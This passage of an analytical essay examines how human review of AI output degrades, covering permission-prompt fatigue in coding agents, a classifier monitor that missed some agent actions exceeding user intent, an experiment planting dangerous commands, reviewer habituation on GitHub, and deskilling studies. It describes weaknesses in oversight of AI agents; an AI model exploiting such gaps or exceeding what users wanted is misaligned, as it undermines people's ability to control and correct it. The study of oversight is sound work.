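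The episode also suggests that work-arounds don't always hide a shortage. Anthropic could see the settings, took them as evidence that manual approval wasn't working, and changed the product. Gusto, one of its customers, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. Work-arounds can be a very good signal of a shortage, but an employer that never looks at its developers' settings will miss it.

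### When the rule is the problem

The prescribed review is often not worth doing, although the argument so far assumes that it is. *Managerial workarounds in three European DRG systems*, a study of hospital payment systems, notes that many work-arounds begin as improvised fixes for procedures that are badly designed or too restrictive. A developer who silences a hundred prompts about harmless commands may have more attention left for the prompt that matters.

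There is some evidence that many of Claude Code's permission prompts were unnecessary. Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer prompts when the company confined the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area where it could work freely. The company considers this safe, which implies that a technical barrier could handle whatever most of those prompts guarded against. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. If users had simply stopped caring, they would presumably approve the plans too.

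Experienced users may have changed how they oversee the agent rather than stopped overseeing it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving every step to stepping in when something went wrong. This is reasonable, though interruptions are a weak measure of safety. A user may interrupt because the agent is slow, and can't interrupt a harmful command that has already finished.

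Letting one AI approve another's actions can also be an improvement, depending on what it replaces. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and the company says it is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. But the classifier blocked far more planted dangerous commands than hurried human testers did.

### Telling the two apart

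Hospitals have been studying for longer than software companies whether the checks people bypass are useful. Prescribing software may warn doctors of a wrong dose or a dangerous drug combination, and doctors override most of these warnings. Overrides are usually permitted, so they aren't strictly work-arounds, but they raise the same question.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, had clinicians review the patient records behind 382 drug alerts in a Seoul emergency department. Only 28 of the alerts were relevant to the patient. The doctors had overridden 355 alerts, and the clinicians judged 340 of those overrides to be justified, so the doctors were mostly correcting a bad system. They could tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones to some extent, since they overrode 96% of the irrelevant alerts, but they also overrode 15 of the 28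 relevant ones (54%).

These numbers probably overstate how bad the alerts were, because the researchers chose alert types that doctors often overrode, and the clinicians did not always agree. The study also shows that logs can overstate how often doctors heed alerts. The hospital's log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but in 155 of those cases the doctor had removed the prescription and then ordered the same one again within 48 hours.

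How often people override a check does not show whether they are right to do so. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and that between 29% and 100% of the overrides were appropriate. Appropriateness depended heavily on the type of alert. Overrides of allergy warnings were mostly appropriate, while for warnings about drug interactions the appropriate share ranged from 0% to 95%.

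An organisation that reviews AI output could use the same method. It would take a random sample of the outputs approved through a work-around, give experts enough time to examine them, and compare their error rate with that of fully reviewed outputs. It should do this separately for each type of output, because a work-around may be safe for formatting changes but dangerous for changes to a payment system. The breadth of a permission rule is a useful clue even before sampling. A user who allows a code formatter has judged a known tool, whereas a user who allows any Python program has approved commands that nobody has written yet. Auto mode applies this distinction by keeping users' narrow rules and ignoring the broad ones.

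Timing can also help show why reviewers skip a step. If they are short of time, they should skip it more often in busy weeks, but if the step is useless, they should skip it about as often in quiet weeks as in busy ones. A habit that began in a busy period can become permanent, so a steady rate is weaker evidence that the step is useless than a rate that follows the workload is that reviewers are short of time.

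The most direct way to test whether a work-around hides a shortage is to remove it. Lee, Wedlock and colleagues did this in *How coping can hide larger systems problems* (2019), using a simulation of the vaccine supply in the Indian state of Bihar, where staff made many more deliveries than the official schedule allowed. When the simulated staff could make extra trips as needed, 56% of the people who came for a vaccine received it. When they had to follow the schedule, only 13% did, and each dose cost more than three times as much to deliver. The extra trips were clearly worth making, but they concealed how badly the official schedule would have performed. When the researchers increased the population by 10%, the share of people who received a vaccine fell to 52%, even though staff made more trips.

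A review team could restore the full procedure for part of its work for a few weeks, then look at the queue and the errors caught. If the queue grows and reviewers catch many more errors, the work-around was hiding a shortage that mattered. If the queue grows but reviewers catch almost no additional errors, the procedure probably required unnecessary reviews. Reviewers who know about the trial may read more carefully than usual, so the organisation should compare them with colleagues who also know about it but keep their usual routine.

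None of these tests would have detected the lost learning at the engine plant. One production manager told Morrison that a handful of people had designed a new layout without involving the rest of the work group, and that it was working reasonably well. An inspector would have had no reason to object to the layout. To find a similar loss in AI review, an organisation would have to test the reviewers as well as the outputs. For example, it could ask people who have spent months approving an agent's changes to find a fault in the resulting system.

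## How uneventful approvals lower attention

Reviewers can get worse at checking an AI's work while following the prescribed procedure exactly, simply because the AI is usually right. A developer may still open every proposed change and scroll to the end before approving it, as in the first month, but no longer expect to find anything wrong. This can happen even in a team with enough reviewers and no work-arounds.

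### Bias, complacency and habituation

Psychologists who study pilots and other operators of automated systems use two older terms for lapses of this kind. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over other evidence, including one's own judgement. For example, it can lead a radiologist to accept a bleed that the software marked by mistake, or to overlook a real one because the software didn't mark it. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little, typically because it seems reliable and other work competes for attention.

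Habituation often occurs together with these two, but the three appear under different conditions.

| Term | What goes wrong | When to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The reviewer prefers the AI's answer to contrary evidence | Possibly from the first output |
| Automation complacency | The reviewer checks too little while doing other work | When other tasks compete for attention |
| Habituation | The reviewer pays less attention to each new item | After many similar items without incident |

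Habituation predicts that review will get worse over time even if the workload and the AI stay the same. Complacency can explain a decline if reviewers take on more and more other work. Automation bias alone does not explain a decline, because it can be as strong in the first month as in the twentieth.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental research, found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. Practice alone did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. Bias also affected teams, so adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. Users of AI agents seem especially prone to complacency because they usually oversee the agent while trying to finish their own task.

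### Why reviewers rarely learn of their mistakes

When a reviewer rejects an output, they immediately have to explain the problem, and somebody has to wait. Approving it usually causes no trouble. Even if the output is faulty, the fault may surface months later, in another department, or never.

When uneventful approvals lower a reviewer's attention, two feedback loops follow. In the reinforcing loop, a reviewer who reads less closely finds fewer errors, so the AI seems more reliable, which gives the reviewer reason to read even less closely. In the balancing loop, the reviewer misses more errors, later learns of some of them, and becomes more careful. Whether reviewers stay attentive depends largely on how often and how soon they learn of the errors they missed.

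Suppose a reviewer reads 80 outputs a week, of which 8 are faulty, and catches 85.5% of the faulty ones, so about 1.2 errors a week get through. If the reviewer later hears about one in ten of these, that happens about once every nine weeks, after some 630 approvals. If the detection rate falls to 70%, it happens about every four weeks, after some 310 approvals. This corrective feedback becomes more frequent as review gets worse, but the reviewer still makes hundreds of approvals without hearing of a mistake.

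As the AI improves, reviewers hear about missed errors less often, so they get less correction. If only one output in a hundred is faulty, a reviewer who still catches 85.5% of the faulty outputs will hear about a missed error about once every 20 months.

Errors may also be harder to notice simply because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, because they had learned to stop searching sooner.

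If AI review works the same way, the detection rate (d) falls as the error rate (p) falls, so an organisation can't measure its reviewers' detection rate while the AI is poor and assume the same rate after the AI improves. The lower detection rate doesn't make a better AI more dangerous overall, because there are fewer errors to miss. In a thousand of those images, the volunteers would miss about 35 targets when targets were common and about 3 when they were rare. The comparison with visual search is loose, though, since reading a code change takes much longer than glancing at a picture and requires more reasoning.

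### What brings attention back

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the controlled study of 36 people who were confident while missing silent defects, also tested what happens after reviewers see the AI fail. Each participant did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. In the other two, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem.

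Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. A single success seems to have been enough to undo the warning effect of the failure.

This would be a very fast loss of attention, but only six people had the correct task in between. Across the whole study, participants were no better at catching silent defects after a visible failure than before one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

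Telling participants how they had done had a stronger effect. After the first three tasks they saw the results of their work, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They ran additional checks about as often as before, but more of those checks could expose the defect, and participants were better at recognising what the checks showed. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, and at least one participant had begun to suspect a trap. Still, it fits the idea that reviewers do badly partly because they rarely learn of their mistakes.

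General knowledge of the risks doesn't seem to have the same effect. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers apparently don't treat other people's accidents as evidence about the risk of their own approvals.

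The same survey suggests that developers' attention to permission prompts can fade even when they still review code carefully. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Permission prompts look much alike and arrive many times a day, whereas each code change is at least somewhat different. Developers would therefore be more likely to habituate to prompts, which are also what the largest experiment studied.

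### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment and approved or rejected its permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

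Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected only 6 that it had let through.

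The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but it accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses. If testers had caught 17% throughout, they would have rejected about 179 commands instead of 143. The other 874 misses would have happened anyway, so the problem was mostly that review was weak from the start. However, testers may have brought habits from their own work. Claude Code's users ordinarily reject only 3% of permission prompts, so many testers had probably approved prompts without reading them before the session began.

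Most prompts in ordinary use are presumably harmless. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at about the same 3% rate, then after 50 prompts their 5% rejection rate for dangerous commands was barely higher than their rate for safe ones.

Anthropic does not say whether it randomised session length or the point at which the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed from those who had seen five. People who click through prompts quickly see more of them, and some tasks produce long runs of harmless requests. Either could make the figures decline even if no tester became less careful. Randomly assigning testers to see the command after 5, 25 or 60 prompts would remove this problem. Separating habituation from ordinary tiredness would also require giving some testers a break before the command appeared.

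The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. But they had no project of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers working on their own code could well have a higher catch rate. The setting casts less doubt on the decline within sessions, since the testers had little to lose throughout.

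Reviewers can pay attention and still not understand the command they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 31 of those the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Confusing prompts could help explain the low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, though the company describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous. They would explain the decline only if the later commands were also harder to understand.

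As with its figures on permission settings, Anthropic had an interest in a low human score. But its argument relied mainly on the comparison with the classifier, and the decline during sessions was only a supporting detail. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, wanted independent confirmation of the company's claims about a different security problem, but accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real". His agreement is based on experience with such tools, not on a replication. The experiment is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands in long series of prompts, and moderate evidence that the series itself is the cause.

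### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Test sessions last hours at most, but Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline over months in public software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents between January and July 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They divided the reviews into ten groups, or deciles, by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

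| Measure | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that formally requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The reviewers approved more often and wrote 22% fewer comments. The median size of the pull requests did not fall, so the change cannot be explained by later ones being shorter. Between the first and second halves of their own reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. The overall approval rate rose by 6.7 percentage points between the halves, less than the 14.5 points between the first and last deciles, because each half averages over several months of gradual change.

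Even in the last decile, only 42% of reviews ended in approval, and many reviewers left comments without a formal verdict. Permission prompts are approved far more often, and "rubber-stamping" would be a poor description of these reviews.

Reviewers also took longer to respond after a pull request was opened. The median wait rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think that pull requests spent more time in a queue and that reviewers spent less time reading them, though the researchers had no record of reading time. If so, overload could explain part of the decline without any habituation. But the link between waiting time and approval was close to zero, which counts against the idea that reviewers were approving changes mainly to clear a backlog.

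To check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human-written code from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of human-written changes and 30.7% of AI-written ones. By June, the approval rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 percentage points below the rate for AI-written changes.

In September, two of the researchers and a colleague reanalysed the data in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026). They confirmed the rise in approval of AI-written code but called it small. For human-written code, they reported no clear trend, whereas the June paper had reported a decline. With either result, general leniency cannot explain the rise for AI-written code.

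The September analysis also makes the fall in the number of comments look less alarming, because the comments that reviewers did write were as long and as technically specific at the end as at the beginning. Changes in approval tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, although the researchers had expected the language to deteriorate first, as an early warning of more lenient decisions.

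### When checking less is the right decision

The rival explanation is that the AI has improved, so reviewers approve more of its work and check it less because checking has become less useful. People often do the same with a new colleague who proves competent.

The value of extra attention does depend on the error rate. Spending m more minutes on an output is worthwhile if

p × (gain in detection rate) × (cost of an escaped error) > cost of m minutes

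In the earlier example, spending 15 more minutes reading each output raised the detection rate from 70% to 85.5%. If one output in ten is faulty, reviewers catch one more error for every 65 outputs, which takes about 16 extra hours of reading. If one output in a hundred is faulty, catching one more error takes about 160 hours. That would be well worth the time if the error deleted customer records, but absurd if it were a misaligned button.

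A large enough improvement in the AI can make up for having no review. The reviewer with 80 outputs a week released about 1.2 faulty ones when the error rate was 10%. At an error rate of 1%, the same reviewer could approve everything unread and release only 0.8. A reviewer who relaxes as the AI improves may therefore be making a sensible choice, although this comparison ignores that some errors are more serious than others.

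People seem to ration their attention. Some AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues, in interviews before their experiment, that they checked important work and deliberately let trivial work through. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, the share who often approved requests without close review was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for access to the internet and connected tools (36%).

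Other findings are harder to reconcile with good judgement. Developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did, though they should have been the most careful. They may have had other safeguards, or used their agents on harmless parts of the work. One interviewee in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted that, when busy, they might not notice that they had stopped thinking about what they accepted, so they were not deliberately rationing their attention.

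### Why the approval figures fit both explanations

Yu and colleagues favoured habituation in their June paper, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They argued that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. This argument is weak because reviewers usually comment when they find something to discuss. If the code contained fewer problems, reviewers reading just as closely as before would still comment less and approve more. This could also explain why comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most.

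The comparison with human-written code has a similar limitation. Approval rose only for AI-written code, which suggests that reviewers did not become more lenient in general, but the same would have happened if only the AI-written code had improved.

In separate models for 343 reviewers, approval generally rose with the number of AI pull requests a person had already reviewed, and the date added almost nothing. If better agents had caused the rise, approval should have increased for everyone at about the same date, including people who had only just started reviewing. The result therefore slightly favours a change in the reviewers. However, the median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, and each person's experience increases with the date, so the two effects are difficult to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, in which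 case the code they reviewed would really have improved with their experience.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the missing information. Suppose reviewers formally request changes whenever they find an error, and only then. The share of reviews requesting changes is then the error rate (p) times the detection rate (d). The invented rates below reproduce the observed fall in that share from 11.2% to 5.6%.

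| | Error rate (p) | Detection rate (d) | Changes requested | Escaped errors, as a share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 14% | 80% | 11.2% | 2.8% |
| Later, if the AI improved | 7% | 80% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Later, if attention fell | 14% | 40% | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The reviewers' records would be identical in the last two rows, but one row has six times as many escaped errors as the other. A mixture of the two seems more likely than either extreme, since the agents received updates during 2025.

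Anthropic's experiment avoids this ambiguity because it held the quality of the item under review constant. The planted command was dangerous whether it appeared early or late, so no improvement in the AI could have made it right to approve. The experiment is therefore better evidence of declining attention than the GitHub data. But it does not show that the decline is harmful in practice, because that depends on how often real agents propose dangerous commands. If they do so once in 100,000 prompts, most people would be right not to read every prompt, and a technical barrier would be a more sensible response than closer attention. If they do so once in a thousand, a developer who approves hundreds of prompts a day will encounter one every few days.

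The experiment measured detection in an artificial setting and the GitHub studies measured approval in a real one, but neither measured how many faulty outputs there were to find. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu and colleagues say the cleanest test would be the rate of defects found after merging, which their data did not include. Another test would be to give fresh reviewers a shuffled, undated sample of early and late pull requests, with plenty of time to review them, and see whether the later code was better.

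Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect the problem to pass as users get used to agents, much as users learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of an unfinished plan. They also argue that agents change faster than people can adapt. The second argument seems stronger, because an update can make previously justified trust unjustified.

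Suppose the reviewer who checks 80 outputs a week has sensibly relaxed, because only 1% of outputs are faulty, and now catches 20% of errors. An update then raises the error rate to 5%. A reviewer who still caught 85.5% of errors would go from finding about two every three weeks to finding three or four every week, and would notice almost at once. The relaxed reviewer goes from finding one error every six weeks to finding fewer than one a week, which is easy to dismiss as bad luck. Meanwhile, the faulty outputs they approve rise from about two every three weeks to more than three a week.

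## How reviewers lose skill and why managers misread the cause

A reviewer who has relaxed can start reading closely again, perhaps after one bad surprise, but close reading helps less if they no longer know how to recognise a fault. Reviewer skill (S) needs upkeep, which is easy to postpone in a busy week.

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain why organisations keep postponing this kind of work even when everyone agrees it is worthwhile. They had done more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. Quality programmes made companies more successful, yet fewer than 10% of the thousand largest American firms had a well-developed one.

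### Working harder and working smarter

Their explanation starts from a simple product:

performance = time spent working × capability

In a factory, capability might be the number of usable parts a worker makes in an hour. Working 20% longer each week raises output by about 20%, but only while the overtime lasts, whereas a 20% rise in capability makes every later hour more productive. Repenning and Sterman therefore treat capability as a stock. Training, maintenance and better methods add to it, and it declines as machines wear out and procedures go out of date.

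When performance falls short of what managers want, four feedback loops can follow.

| Loop | What people do | What happens to performance |
|---|---|---|
| Work harder (balancing) | Take fewer breaks, work longer | Rises at once, while the effort lasts |
| Work smarter (balancing) | Train, repair, improve methods | Rises after months or years, and lasts longer |
| Shortcuts (balancing) | Skip training and maintenance to free hours for production | Rises at once, then falls as capability drains |
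| Reinvestment (reinforcing) | Have less time for upkeep as performance falls, or more as it rises | Moves further in the direction it was already going |

An organisation falls into the capability trap when shortcuts make the reinvestment loop run downward. People skip upkeep to meet a target, capability declines, the target becomes harder to meet, and they skip more upkeep.

Much of the fieldwork behind this model took place at one division of an American carmaker. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) reports on 64 interviews about two programmes there. One cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one. The other was meant to speed up the design of new products and mostly failed, although the same executive led both.

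They give four reasons why people neglect upkeep. Faulty products pile up visibly on the floor, while their causes stay hidden. Upkeep also takes time to show results, and those results are uncertain. Finally, managers want to recover the money they have already put into faulty products. At least the first three reasons apply to AI review. For example, managers can see the review queue on a dashboard, but nobody can see reviewers losing their skills.

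### Better before worse

Suppose the review team, on top of its 200 hours for review and repair, spends 20 hours a week on keeping up its skill. Its skill is 90%, and a 30-minute review achieves 95% of that, which gives the 85.5% detection rate used in earlier examples. As before, one output in ten is faulty. Output then rises from 400 to 440 a week, and the team cancels the 20 hours of upkeep to find time for the extra reviews. Suppose also that skill without upkeep shrinks by 1% of its current level each month. (This rate is invented.)

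| | Outputs reviewed a week | Skill (S) | Errors caught | Faulty outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With upkeep, 40 outputs left waiting | 400 | 90% | 34 | 6 |
| Without upkeep, first week | 440 | 90% | 38 | 6 |
| After nine months | 440 | 82% | 34 | 10 |
| After two years | 440 | 71% | 30 | 14 |

For about nine months, the team catches more errors a week than it would have with upkeep, and it has no queue. Repenning and Sterman describe a similar "grace period" when supervisors put off maintaining their machines. It occurs because skipping upkeep frees hours immediately, while capability declines slowly.

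The number of reviews a team completes doesn't depend on its skill, and a reviewer who can't see the faults may even finish sooner. This makes lost skill harder to notice than wear in factory machines, which eventually turn out fewer good parts. In the table, the weekly count of reviews stays at 440 throughout. Caught errors fall from 38 to 30, but this looks as if the AI has improved.

Losing skill doesn't by itself put a review team in the capability trap. In the factory, lower output creates more pressure, which closes the loop. In review, the pressure rises only when the errors reviewers missed come back as repair work, so the team can get worse for some time before the loop closes.

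Managers can also cut practice several times before skill starts to fall. Suppose practice adds three percentage points of skill a year and forgetting removes one. If managers halve the practice, skill still rises by half a point a year and the cut appears harmless. If they halve it again, skill falls by a quarter of a point a year, too slowly for anyone to connect the decline with the decision.

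### Six extra hours

Repenning and Sterman use an example to explain why experience doesn't teach managers to avoid the trap. Managers need six more hours of productive work a week from each employee. They believe people are slacking, so they apply pressure. Employees find two of the hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers credit all six extra hours to effort, so they overestimate the effect of their pressure threefold.

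In the self-confirming attribution error, managers wrongly blame poor performance on slacking, act on that belief, and get a result that seems to prove them right. When performance drops months later because capability has declined, they conclude that people are slacking again.

A manager could misread why reviewers are completing more reviews. If a reviewer frees six hours by cutting two hours of breaks and four hours of practice, that is enough time for 12 extra 30-minute reviews, but only 4 of them come from extra effort. The manager sees all 12 and may decide that the reviewer had been slow or that the practice was unnecessary. The manager may then ask for another 12, which is a step towards the kind of overload known as the adaptation trap. With no practice left to cancel, the reviewer would have to spend less time on each review.

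When an error that passed review is later discovered, the approval log records who approved it but not the training session that person missed a year earlier. People tend to look for causes close to the event, and psychologists have long found that they blame individuals too much and circumstances too little. A manager's natural response is to monitor reviewers more closely, for example by requiring a form for every approval, which takes up more of the reviewers' time.

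Employees often make the error harder to correct. At the companies Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers routinely hid serious design problems because they feared punishment. Engineers at one firm called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". Reviewers who have cancelled their practice to meet a target are unlikely to say so, particularly if the manager has just praised them for meeting it.

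AI help is another source of confusion, because people can perform well with it and badly without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants could ask for AI help in the middle phase. Those who asked for it did worse once it was removed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing data on AI adoption mostly record people using skills they already have, and are much less useful for judging whether people are acquiring new ones. It does not claim proof that AI erodes learning on a large scale.

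The evidence for the attribution error is suggestive. At the carmaker, managers blamed the failed design programme on undisciplined engineers, while the engineers said they had never had time to learn the new tools. Repenning and Sterman side with the engineers. But both groups had a reputation to protect, and the interviews took place after both programmes had ended. The researchers had also looked for one dramatic success and one failure, which helps to find a mechanism but is little use for learning how common it is. Some teams do have slack, and even in the example a third of the gain came from effort.

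The successful programme does offer some support. One supervisor there said that to improve, people had to give up the theory that "someone is screwing up" and fix the problem. But manufacturing also gave quicker feedback than product design, where results can take years. AI review probably resembles product design in this respect, so slow results would give its managers little help in correcting a wrong belief.

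### What AI removes from a reviewer's week

Reviewers plausibly keep their skill by doing the task themselves, finding out later whether their judgements were right, and teaching juniors. Developers who write code learn what mistakes look like by tracking down their own. Explaining a decision to a junior colleague forces the reviewer to have a reason for it.

AI can reduce how much reviewers learn from practice, colleagues and outcomes. The agent now writes the code and often fixes its own bugs, and the junior asks the AI instead of a colleague. Outcomes also teach reviewers less, because a better AI leaves them fewer errors to find. Similarly, at Morrison's engine plant, engineers who planned alone finished the job, but the operators learned nothing.

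Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying problem, the irony of automation, in industrial process control. The more the system does, the less prepared operators are to take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but operators who otherwise only monitor the system no longer get any practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after long enough spent only monitoring, they may overshoot back and forth around the target like a beginner.

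Reviewers' skills may deteriorate even though they depend mostly on judgement and knowledge, rather than the physical control Bainbridge was describing. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites research by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots in automated cockpits were especially likely to lose skills such as navigation and recalling procedures. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn that, because developers commonly train AI on human feedback, poor oversight could create a further loop by shaping the next system that people have to oversee.

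Someone who reviews 80 AI-written code changes a week probably becomes very good at reviewing if they learn which of their approvals were mistakes, as the participants who saw their results did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Without that feedback, they get practice at approving changes, but it is much less clear that they get better at detecting errors.

### Polish and Norwegian endoscopists

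The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Once the centres had AI, they switched it on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors who performed the examinations without AI had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

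Before the doctors started using the AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they started using it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

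There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors had lost skill. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been hurrying, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

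The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI because using it lowers the unassisted detection rate it is compared with. A change in the patients or the pace of work would explain the figures equally well, since it would lower detection both with and without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), likewise cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

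Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill after an average of 27.6 years' experience. To rule out other gradual influences, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time, but this also counts against deskilling. They suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, the detection rate (d) fell while the skill (S) stayed about the same.

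A newer trial fits that interpretation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
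|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a lasting loss as large as the fall seen in Poland looks unlikely. But the AI hadn't improved their results. If they had mostly ignored it, they would have had little chance to become dependent on it.

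The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. These doctors gained more than a year of ordinary experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also carried out 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who no longer had the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the effect might be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that stops using AI, but a team that reviews AI output every day is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

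Even there, the evidence is mixed. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a study of 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations over three years, some with AI and some without. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the rest showed no significant change. Ordinary learning over the three years could hide some harm here too, but the study showed no sign of the rapid decline reported from Poland.

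### Learning a skill with AI help

The evidence that people fail to acquire new skills when they use AI is stronger than the evidence that they lose skills they already have. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a code library none had used before. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

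In the study, which was done at Anthropic, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily have been chance. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had little commercial reason to want this result.

Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested debugging, code reading and understanding of concepts, because people need these skills to oversee AI-written code. It did not test code writing. The gap between programmers who used AI and those who didn't was largest in debugging. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors that programmers without AI ran into and had to resolve themselves.

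How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns.

| Pattern of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
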